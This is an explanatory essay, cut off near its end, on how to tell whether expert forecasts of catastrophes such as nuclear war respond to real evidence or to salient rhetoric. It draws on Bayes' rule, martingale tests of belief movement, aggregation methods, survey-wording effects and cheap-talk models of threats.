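# Do expert forecasts of catastrophe respond to evidence or to salient rhetoric?

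## What catastrophe forecasts are and who makes them

A catastrophe forecast is a stated probability that a very harmful event, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a disaster involving artificial intelligence, will happen by a given date. Specialists in the subject make these forecasts, as do people with a good record of predicting other things. Governments and private individuals use them to decide how much to give up to avoid a danger. Forecasters also revise their numbers, sometimes sharply, and it is often unclear whether they are responding to a change in the danger or in how much people are hearing about it.

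In early October 2022, for example, Russia had just annexed four Ukrainian regions and promised to defend them by every means it had. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, had written that the nuclear threats were "certainly not a bluff", according to CounterVortex's *Russia keeps escalating nuclear war threats*. The Russian army was also losing ground. It had withdrawn from the town of Lyman, and Baranovskaya (2022), in *How high is the risk of Putin using a nuclear weapon?*, described a successful Ukrainian counteroffensive across four regions. On 3 October Samotsvety (2022), a small group of forecasters that publishes its track record, posted a probability of a nuclear strike on London that was about double its March figure. The members' written reasons mention both President Vladimir Putin's speeches and Russia's defeats. Because the speeches and defeats came within the same few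 weeks, the rise alone does not show what caused it.

### The parts of a forecast

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked for the probability that one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people, within a five-year period, by 2045. The question specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the respondent supplies the probability. The median answer from 110 nuclear specialists was 5%. Without the threshold and the deadline, that number would mean very little, because "a 5% chance of nuclear war" could refer to one small detonation next year or to the end of civilisation some time this century.

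How much the threshold matters is easy to see in Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, which gives median answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. These are the medians for superforecasters, people with proven accuracy on short-range questions:

| Outcome due to nuclear weapons | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
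| More than 1,000 deaths in a single event | 4% | (no question) | (no question) |
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The 2030 figures in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 4,000. A newspaper could call any of these figures "the risk of nuclear war".

Forecasts with different deadlines can be compared by converting them to annual rates. If the risk in each year is a constant *a*, the probability over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. The nuclear specialists in the XPT gave 1% for the middle row by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. Williams and colleagues converted each of those answers to an annual rate of 0.11% or 0.12%. The 2100 forecast is eight times the 2030 forecast because it covers a longer period, and it doesn't imply that the specialists were more alarmed about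 the later decades.

The format of the answer can also affect estimates, at least among people who rarely deal with small probabilities. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that people in the accompanying public survey gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be weaker among the tournament's own participants.

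### From individual answers to a group number

Most published forecasts summarize several people's answers, and the result depends on how those answers are combined. Samotsvety listed all seven of its members' answers to one question, the probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month: 0.1%, 2%, 4%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 27%. The median, or middle answer, is 7%. The arithmetic mean is 8.2%, because the 27% pulls it up. The group published 5.3%, which matches the result of dropping the highest and lowest answers, converting the other five to odds (*p* divided by 1 − *p*), taking the geometric mean of the odds, and converting it back to a probability. Applied to all seven answers, the same method gives 4.0%.

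So the same set of opinions can yield a probability between 4% and 8%, depending on a choice unrelated to Russia. Samotsvety changed its published estimates the day after its post appeared to correct an aggregation error. Someone who saw only the headline figure could have mistaken the correction for a response to new evidence.

Researchers often report medians because one extreme answer has little effect on them. If the most worried of the seven forecasters had said 90% instead of 27%, the median would still be 7%. But the median also hides real changes of mind among the most and least worried forecasters. And it can change when the group's membership does. Without the forecaster who said 0.1%, it would have been 7.5%, even though nobody had changed their opinion.

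The choice of rule matters more when forecasts differ by factors of thousands, as they do for nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%. The highest answer alone brings the mean to at least 0.0025%, 500,000 times the lowest answer.

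*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate way to combine forecasts, which gives extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then "extremizes" the group's number by pushing it away from 50%, for example from 30% to 10%. The reasoning is that if many people lean the same way because of different information, their pooled information supports a number further from 50% than their average. Mellers and colleagues also warn that too much extremizing can be harmful where rare, enormous events dominate and the historical record looks deceptively calm. Nuclear war and pandemics plausibly fit that description, which is a reason for caution about any procedure that automatically lowers a small probability.

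### The producers

Domain experts qualify through their knowledge of the subject. Williams and colleagues required at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree, but did not screen for forecasting ability. They emailed 514 people and advertised through professional organisations. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 met the standard and 110 completed the first survey. To avoid recruiting a single school of thought, the researchers asked prospective participants to nominate two people they would largely agree with and two they would largely disagree with.

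Superforecasters, by contrast, qualify by their accuracy, whatever their specialism. The label comes from a tournament that began in 2011, funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) explains how the winning group found its best people. Over two years the group's volunteers answered 199 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012.

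The organisers graded every answer with the Brier score, the sum of squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. After the first year the researchers took the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, and put them in five teams of 12. In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin, whereas they should have slipped back towards the average if luck had produced their first-year scores.

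That is good evidence of skill on questions that closed within months. Even on those questions, the superforecasters' average score improved from 0.25 in the first week to 0.07 in the last. They were far more accurate when the answer was near, an advantage that a forecast made now about 2045 doesn't have.

Open platforms take answers from anyone who registers. The best known is Metaculus, which Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes as a forecasting platform and aggregation engine. Platforms are useful for studying change because users can revise their answers at any time. But in October 2022, as Samotsvety noted, Metaculus did not accept probabilities below 1%, so a tenfold rise from 0.05% to 0.5% could not have appeared there. Nearly identical questions can also have different forecasts. On Samotsvety's list of Metaculus questions,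 one about a death from a "deliberate" nuclear detonation by 2024 stood at 7%, and one about a death from a "non-test" detonation before 2024 stood at 12%. The second also covers accidents, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of five percentage points.

Prediction markets estimate probabilities from bets instead of stated beliefs. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of $0.60 implies a probability of 60%. In the IARPA tournaments, Mellers and colleagues found that the best polls of forecasters, combined with the best aggregation methods, were often at least as accurate as markets. Markets are also harder to use for the largest catastrophes, such as global nuclear war, because traders who bet correctly may not survive to be paid.

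Language models also make forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that they are approaching top human performance, having judged a year earlier that they could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

### Why forecasters get so little feedback

People learn to give good probabilities by finding out quickly and often how their earlier forecasts turned out. Weather forecasters get this feedback daily, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites them as a particularly well-calibrated profession. When they give rain a 70% chance, it rains about 70% of the time. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that late, misleading or absent feedback restricts learning. They describe an earlier study in which political professionals forecast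 events up to five years ahead and struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance.

Catastrophe forecasters have almost none of the conditions that help weather forecasters. The events are rare. Nuclear weapons have killed people in only one war, in 1945, and the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the circumstances then are relevant now. Forecasters would need many more instances of use and near misses to become well calibrated. They usually start from the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but CNN (2022) noted that this rate is zero for a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides, while the risk plainly is not. Catastrophe forecasts also look far ahead, whereas most of the evidence that some people forecast better than chance comes from questions one to six months ahead, according to Williams and colleagues.

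Even when a forecast's deadline passes, the catastrophe has almost never happened, and its absence is little evidence of who forecast well. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 5%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.0002 and 0.005 on a scale that runs to 2. Establishing which forecaster was better calibrated would take a great many such questions. According to Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 President John Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at one in 100. The crisis ended without a war, which is consistent with both estimates.

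Researchers have two partial substitutes. They can score forecasters on nearer events, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* did with 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, about three years after the tournament. They can also use reciprocal scoring, in which each participant predicts what the others will say. Williams and colleagues asked every participant to guess the median expert's forecast, and cite earlier work in which forecasts made this way could be as accurate as forecasts with rewards tied to the truth. Reciprocal scoring is awkward for studying what moves a forecast, because if a whole panel overreacted to the same headline, a member who anticipated the overreaction would score well.

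### Evidence, salience and rhetoric

Evidence here means an observation more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Many specialists would count Iran's acquisition of a nuclear weapon as evidence. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues said it would raise the forecast of nuclear catastrophe by half.

Salience is the amount of attention an event or statement attracts, regardless of its bearing on the risk. A North Korean nuclear test would lead the news in most countries, yet the median participant in the same survey said it would not change the forecast.

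Rhetoric consists of public statements meant to influence an audience. One example is Medvedev's insistence that Russia was not bluffing, which was probably aimed at Kyiv and the NATO governments. Rhetoric can also be evidence, since the speaker may mean it. Forecasts can be rhetoric too. Brookings suspected that some of the highest estimates in October 2022 were "likely inflated" to push policymakers to act, though it did not show this for any particular forecaster.

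One event can combine evidence, rhetoric and salience. Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions was evidence because it changed the legal and military position. British Pugwash's *The Extension of Russian Nuclear Weapon Use Risk to the Ukrainian Theatre* argued that the war now seemed to fall within the terms of Russian nuclear doctrine, which widened the scope for miscalculation. The accompanying promise to defend the territory "by all the means available" was rhetoric. Together, the annexation and the promise put nuclear weapons back in the news. Podvig (2022), in *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat*, observed that the subject had faded into the background in the preceding months. A forecaster who raised a probability that week could have been responding to the evidence, the rhetoric or the news coverage, and might not have known which.

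### Who uses the numbers

Some users are private individuals. Samotsvety wrote its October post partly for people wondering whether to leave London. It used its probabilities to estimate that those who stayed another one to three months would lose an expected 2 to 300 hours of life.

Governments use such numbers for larger decisions. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, reported that in autumn 2022 US intelligence saw a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The forecast was conditional, so the overall probability also depended on how likely an encirclement was. After a briefing on this intelligence, President Joe Biden feared nuclear "Armageddon", which apparently set off a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later acknowledged that such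 concerns were part of why the US was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons, and said that even a move "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be very serious.

Whether anyone should state such numbers is disputed. Brookings argues that nobody can determine which subjective estimate of nuclear use is right, and that analysts should map the paths to war instead of assigning probabilities to them. Williams and colleagues respond that describing the chances in words is worse. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% and described it to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean favourable odds. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argued that policy debates already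 rest on unstated forecasts and that researchers should track explicit ones over time, much as economists have tracked inflation expectations since the 1960s.

A forecast tracked over time is only as informative as the reasons it changes. If even insincere threats raise the forecast, a government can gain bargaining power by repeating them. Brookings argued that this happens, with estimates ratcheting up as identical statements accumulate. One of Samotsvety's forecasters thought that the Kremlin's nuclear talk had already worked by October 2022, citing Germany's hesitation to send weapons to Ukraine. But if forecasters learn to discount all threats, they may miss a sincere one.

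## How to tell a response to evidence from a response to attention

How far a threat, or any other observation, should move a forecast depends on the probability the forecaster started with and on how much more common such observations are before catastrophes than at other times. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two. It is simplest in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

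odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable an observation is if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of war between two states this year, or odds of 1 to 99. One state then evacuates its embassy in the other, and the forecaster thinks an evacuation is five times as probable when war is coming as when it is not. The new odds are 5 to 99, a probability of 5/104, or about 4.8%.

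Counting cases shows why the answer is so low. Suppose 10,000 crises look alike to the forecaster, and 100 of them lead to war. If states evacuate embassies in half of those 100 and in a tenth of the other 9,900, then 50 evacuations are followed by war and 990 are not. War follows 50 of the 1,040 evacuations, or 4.8%.

This calculation doesn't depend on how many people hear about the evacuation. An event with a likelihood ratio of 1 should leave the forecast unchanged, however dramatic the pictures are. Once the forecaster knows about the evacuation, further reports of it shouldn't change the forecast either, because newspapers would keep reporting it whether or not war was coming. A forecaster who mistook the second report for independent evidence would multiply by five again and arrive at 20%.

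We can also use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence would have to be to justify an update. A rise from 1% to 6% multiplies the odds by 6.3, so a forecaster who makes that update because of a speech is treating the speech as 6.3 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Few forecasters write down a likelihood ratio, but every update implies one, and other people can judge whether it is believable.

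### What quiet time should do

Suppose the embassy stays open and nothing else happens. The 1% forecast covered twelve months. If the risk is the same every month, the forecast should fall to 1 − 0.99^0.5, or about 0.5%, by the end of June, and to about 0.25% by the end of September. A forecaster who still says 1% at midyear has in effect become more worried, because 1% over six months is an annual rate of about 2%.

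How fast a forecast should fall as its deadline approaches depends on when the event is likely to happen. If war could plausibly start only after an election in December, eleven quiet months would be little evidence against it, and the forecast should stay near 1%. This decline is also expected only for questions with a fixed deadline. A question about "the next month", like Samotsvety's in October 2022 about Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, covers a new month each time someone asks it, so the answer need not decline. Successive answers are forecasts of different events.

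### Why a rational forecast has no predictable direction

A forecaster who expects to say 3% tomorrow, on average, should say 3% today, because any reason to expect a change is something the forecaster already knows. So for a fixed question, today's probability has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, each weighted by its chance of arising. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

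The embassy example follows the rule. In 1,040 of the 10,000 crises there is an evacuation, and the forecast rises to 4.8%. In the other 8,960 there is no evacuation but war still follows in 50, so the forecast should fall to 0.56%. The weighted average of the two is 1%, the same as the original forecast. Anyone who would raise a forecast after an evacuation therefore has to lower it a little when no evacuation comes. If forecasters react to alarming events and ignore their absence, their forecasts will drift upwards, which is the ratcheting that Brookings complained of.

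The steady fall during quiet months follows the same rule. At the start of the year, there is about a 0.5% chance that war will have broken out by midyear, which would put the forecast at 100%, and about a 99.5% chance that the forecast will stand at 0.5%. Weighted by their probabilities, those forecasts also average about 1%. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes the reverse case, a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If he has an even chance of a gaffe each week, his chance of winning with three weeks left is 12.5%. It rises to 25%, 50% and then 100% as each week passes without a gaffe, and drops to zero if he makes one. Small, frequent moves in one direction balance a rare, large move in the other. Most catastrophe forecasts should therefore show long, gentle declines, and a record without a catastrophe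 in it will contain only the declines.

### How high a forecast should climb

The averaging rule limits how often a low forecast can become a high one. Suppose many questions start at 1%, and forecasters stop updating each one as soon as it reaches 6% or resolves. The average of the final numbers must still be 1%. If a fraction *f* of the questions reached 6%, those questions contribute at least 6% × *f* to that average, so *f* is at most one in six.

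If 600 questions each start with a 1% forecast of catastrophe, six should end in catastrophe and at most 100 should ever reach 6%. So even if every forecaster is perfectly rational, as many as 94 forecasts can reach 6% without a catastrophe following, and a false alarm is no sign of a mistake. If 200 of the 600 reached 6%, something would be wrong, but the error might be in the starting forecasts, because forecasts that begin too low will rise too often even when people interpret each piece of news correctly. The questions also have to be reasonably independent, because if forecasts on fifty questions about one war all jump in the same week, they are closer to one observation than to fifty.

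### How much a forecast should move in total

Augenblick and Rabin's own test counts every change in a forecast, however small. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast of probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

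The proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be today's forecast and *q* tomorrow's, and let E stand for the average over the possible values of *q*. The averaging rule gives E[*q*] = *p*. Expected movement is then

E[(*q* − *p*)²] = E[*q*²] − 2*p*E[*q*] + *p*² = E[*q*²] − *p*²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

*p*(1 − *p*) − E[*q*(1 − *q*)] = *p* − *p*² − E[*q*] + E[*q*²] = E[*q*²] − *p*²

The two are equal for each day, so they are equal over any number of days. When the question resolves, no uncertainty remains, so the expected total movement is *p*(1 − *p*) at the starting forecast. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and a forecast of whether both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25%. Half the time, the first coin is tails and the forecast drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. The other half of the time, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement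 of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

A forecast that starts at 1% has an expected total of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. Here are four paths it might take:

| Path of the forecast | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|
| 1%, 0% | 0.0001 |
| 1%, 6%, 1%, 0% | 0.0051 |
| 1%, 6%, 1%, 6%, 1%, 0% | 0.0101 |
| 1%, 100% | 0.9801 |

The second path looks like a scare, with the forecast rising sixfold, returning to its old level and ending at zero when the deadline passes. Its total movement is only about half the expected amount, so the spike is not evidence of overreaction. The expected amount is this high because it averages over all such questions, including the one in a hundred that ends at 100%.

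Two spikes bring the total just above 0.0099, and each further trip up and back adds 0.005. This measure is weak on a single question. Under Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound, the chance of a total twenty times the expected amount is at most 5%, and the forecast would have to make 40 trips to reach that total. The one-in-six limit is a much stronger test of repeated spikes because it applies again each time the forecast returns to 1%. The chance of two climbs to 6% on the same question is therefore at most 1 in 36, and of three at most 1 in 216. However, the researcher has to choose the levels in advance, because choosing them after seeing the chart can make almost any series look improbable.

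The movement test is stronger with many questions, because researchers can compare average movement with the average uncertainty resolved. Augenblick and Rabin did this for more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 world events from 2011 to 2014, using data from the tournament that produced the superforecasters. Their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a habit rather than a run of odd events. Prices for sports matches on Betfair, a large betting exchange, did not move too much on average once the researchers removed the very fast changes that looked like trading noise.

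There is too little data on catastrophes to use the test. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using it unless total movement across the questions is at least 3. A question that starts at 1% has an expected movement of 0.0099, so reaching 3 would take about 300 independent questions followed until they resolved, of which about three would be expected to end in catastrophe. No such set of questions exists for nuclear war.

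The test also doesn't identify what a forecaster was reacting to. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a forecaster can pass despite missing a signal entirely, or despite giving probabilities that would be right for a different process from the real one. A forecaster who sincerely but wrongly believes that angry speeches precede wars, and who updates consistently on that belief, may show no excess movement until the outcomes are known. To detect this mistake, a researcher has to look at the events themselves.

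### Size, speed, reversal and selectivity

Few forecasting questions about catastrophes have resolved, so the practical approach is to examine whether and how forecasts changed around a particular event. Four features of this pattern help distinguish a response to evidence from a response to attention.

One test is whether the event justifies the likelihood ratio implied by the size of the update. For a threat, that depends on how often leaders make similar threats without intending to act. The test has to cover updates that are too small as well as those that are too large. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, combined a controlled experiment with data from betting and financial markets, and found that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. If catastrophe forecasters are similar,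 one panel could overreact to speeches and underreact to a real change in the danger, and averaging all its updates would hide both errors.

Evidence should change a forecast when the evidence becomes known, whereas attention often peaks later. Suppose a government publishes a new nuclear doctrine on Monday and the newspapers only cover it on Thursday. Forecasters who change their estimates only on Thursday appear to be responding to the newspapers. But they may have first learned of the doctrine there, so this check works better on specialists who follow the documents. A slow rise is also suspicious. If a forecast goes from 1% to 5% in equal daily steps after a single announcement, an observer could have predicted the last steps from the first ones, which violates the averaging rule. An annual survey is too infrequent to show either pattern.

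A reversal is a return to the old level with no new evidence to explain it. We would expect this pattern if attention had pushed the forecast up and then moved elsewhere. But a forecast with a fixed deadline should also fall as time passes without a catastrophe. If the risk is constant, a forecast of 6% with six months left should fall to about 3% after three quiet months. If it has dropped to 1%, the additional fall implies evidence about three times as probable without a catastrophe as with one, such as a ceasefire or a withdrawal of forces. If nothing like that happened, either the earlier rise or the later fall was probably too big. Augenblick and Rabin note that when people overreact and correct themselves in the next period, checking directly whether rises tend to precede falls is better than using their own test.

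The last feature, selectivity, separates the two explanations most directly. If two events receive about the same coverage but only one bears much on the risk, a forecaster who follows evidence should revise their forecast only for that one, while a forecaster who follows attention will revise it for both. The nuclear specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues looked selective in this way, since the median expert expected to update on an Iranian bomb but not on a North Korean test. However, they were predicting their responses calmly and in advance, and they might behave differently in the week of a North Korean test.

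Selectivity is hard to measure well. Researchers can count news stories to establish that two events were about equally prominent, but someone has to judge how strong each event is as evidence, preferably before seeing the forecasts. Afterwards, it is too easy to decide that whatever moved the panel must have been important. An event that provided strong evidence but got little coverage is also a useful comparison, because attention can't explain a large update to it.

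### Changes that only look like updates

All four checks assume that the forecast really changed. A published number can change for other reasons, some of which move it more than most news does.

The average forecast can change between surveys because different people answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In 2022, their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date was 2047, but the survey had also expanded from two publication venues to six and had about four times as many respondents. The surveyors looked for an effect of the wider sample and found nothing notable, so most of the 13-year shift was probably a real difference of opinion. Even if the recruitment rules stay the same,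 a frightening year could raise the average estimate of risk without changing anyone's mind if frightened people are more likely to reply. The surest remedy is a matched panel, which compares only people who answered both times.

A question's wording can change a forecast more than a year of events does. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the probability of a milestone by given years, and the other half for the year in which the milestone would reach given probabilities. For machines that beat humans at every task, the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away under the first format and 17 under the second. When the question was about automating all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the date combining both formats was 2116 instead of 2047, although the two milestones are nearly the same. The surveyors weighted the two formats equally, which protects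 comparisons between their own rounds but not comparisons with other surveys.

The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger described an example from the public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament. The tournament team first asked several hundred people for percentages. Their median forecast was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which fell between the forecasts of the superforecasters and those of the experts. The team then showed the same people a list of eight or ten known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer as "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The team had given them no new evidence about extinction,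 but to justify a change from 5% to 1 in 15 million, evidence would have to be almost 800,000 times more probable if humanity survives than if it does not.

It is unclear which set of numbers came closer to what people believed. The second version both changed the format and supplied the examples, so either could explain the difference. When the team removed the least probable examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest remaining figure. The list may have anchored them, or they may just have wanted to say "very unlikely". Percentages can also be hard to interpret. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

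*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "5 in every 100", though the two are equal. If so, someone might need a higher number to express the same worry as a percentage. Some readers also think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. The paper suggests showing a number in several formats at once. When Karger spoke in 2024, the team had not tried the lightning experiment on experts or superforecasters, so nobody could say how much those groups' forecasts depended on the percentage format.

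Sometimes the published description of a question changes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, gave its panellists three scenarios for AI in 2030. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the "rapid" scenario. Readers objected that the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, and the institute corrected its text. At least one superforecaster on the panel had mistakenly answered how likely the scenarios were instead.

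The share of votes an expert expects "rapid" to receive can differ greatly from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and expects 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%. If the expert later decides that only 5% would wrongly choose "rapid", the answer falls to 22%, even though the expert's view of AI hasn't changed. The institute asked about votes because it can count them in 2030 and reward accuracy, while people may still dispute whether progress was rapid. However, a later change in the answer could reflect a new opinion of AI or of the other panellists.

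Shrinking horizons do the opposite and make a changed opinion look stable. In 2022, the XPT's nuclear specialists forecast a 1% chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 and an 8% chance by 2100. By late 2026, about half the time to 2030 had passed. If the specialists thought the yearly risk was unchanged, their 2030 forecast should have halved to about 0.5%, while their 2100 forecast should have fallen only to about 7.6%. If a repeat survey found 1% for 2030 again, the forecast would look steady even though the yearly risk the specialists perceived had doubled.

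Rounding also distorts apparent responses to evidence near zero. A forecaster whose belief moves from 1.4% to 1.6%, and who reports whole numbers, appears to go from 1% to 2%. The published odds double, although the observation had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15. Augenblick and Rabin simulated rounding and found mostly small effects, but their forecasts started at 50%, where a percentage point changes the odds least in proportion. Under the 1% minimum that Metaculus had in October 2022, a forecast that began at 1% could not show the decline that an uneventful period should produce. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can move a forecaster who literally means 0%, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio remain zero. A forecaster who moves from 0% to 0.01% has therefore either broken Bayes' rule or was rounding before.

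### The trouble with judging forecasters after disasters

Forecasters' estimates can also rise with the headlines because forecasters know how people will judge them. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian town of L'Aquila. Prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for not warning the public, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate how always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy if people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe.

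Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor exaggeration, as a simulation of 10,000 outcomes drawn from a bell curve showed. One forecast made perfect use of the available information. Another used the same information but added 2.5 to every prediction, a large exaggeration on a scale where only one outcome in twenty exceeds 1.64. Over all the cases, the perfect forecast had an average error of 0.64, against 2.51 for the exaggerated one. Among the outcomes above 1.64, however, the exaggerated forecast had the smaller average error, 1.16 against 1.35. Extreme outcomes are partly due to unpredictable chance, so even a perfect forecast tends to fall short of them, and an inflated one lands closer.

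The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose a disaster strikes in one year out of 100. One forecaster says 1% every year and another says 30%. In the year of the disaster their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 1.96 and 0.98, so the second forecaster looks better. Over the century the first does better, with an average of 0.02 against 0.19. A forecaster who expects an inquiry only after a disaster has a reason to raise the number whenever the danger is in the news, whether or not the news contains any evidence.

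Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what forecasters predicted, never by what happened. The same applies to anyone who studies how forecasters update. When forecasts correctly rise to 6%, no disaster will follow in 94 of 100 cases. If a researcher collects only cases where no disaster followed, every rise will look like panic. If the researcher collects only disasters, the experts will seem to have been too calm.

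## When a leader's words are evidence

Raising a forecast because of a speech can be rational. Leaders know more about their own intentions than outsiders do, and what they say may reveal some of that knowledge. But a leader who gains when others are afraid has a reason to sound dangerous whether or not he means it. Economists and political scientists have studied how much a listener can learn from such a speaker.

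### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it requires no sacrifice and commits the speaker to nothing. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still convey information if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's. In a simple version of their model, the true danger is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the speaker knows it. The listener wants an accurate estimate, but the speaker wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high.

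The speaker can't credibly announce the exact number, because the listener would expect an exaggeration and subtract it. But two vague messages can be credible. Suppose the listener takes "low" to mean a danger below 0.3 and "high" to mean one above 0.3. The listener's best estimates are then the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants the listener to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. Below 0.3 the speaker does better by saying "low" and above it by saying "high", so both messages are honest. The dividing line falls as the speaker's preferred exaggeration grows. When the exaggeration reaches 0.25, the line is at zero and the listener learns nothing from the message.

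In the example, "high" raises the listener's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.65, but "low" cuts it to 0.15. When a speaker benefits from alarm, their reassurance is therefore better evidence than their alarm. But the listener has to know what the speaker wants. In August 2022, Putin and other Russian officials repeatedly said that nobody should ever start a nuclear war. They were speaking around the time of a review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where Russia had reason to look responsible, and they dropped the theme after the conference failed, according to *The Long Shadow*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

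A costly signal is one that an insincere speaker would lose something by sending. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) summarises the political scientist James Fearon's 1997 distinction between sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs by spending resources immediately, for example on moving troops, and ties its hands by making a later retreat more damaging to itself. A public threat ties a leader's hands if voters or colleagues would punish him for backing down, a penalty that political scientists call an audience cost.

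*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2024) measured the political costs of empty threats in a large randomised experiment on presidential approval. It found that American presidents can control these costs before fighting starts, and can make them large enough to give themselves a reason to fight a war they won't win. A ruler who controls the press and faces no serious election probably suffers less politically for an empty threat. If so, the same words should move a forecast less when they come from him.

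Threats may also create some of the danger they describe. *War Public References and Survey Experiments* (2024) discusses evidence that an adversary's aggressive rhetoric may increase a US president's incentive to fight through its effect on public opinion. If so, a forecaster could reasonably respond to a speech even while believing the speaker was bluffing.

### What one threat is worth

Suppose a government makes nuclear threats in 60% of the months that precede nuclear use and in 30% of other months. A threat then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds and should raise a 1% forecast to about 2%. A month without a threat should lower the forecast to about 0.6%. These rates are invented, and nuclear use has been too rare for anyone to estimate the first one well.

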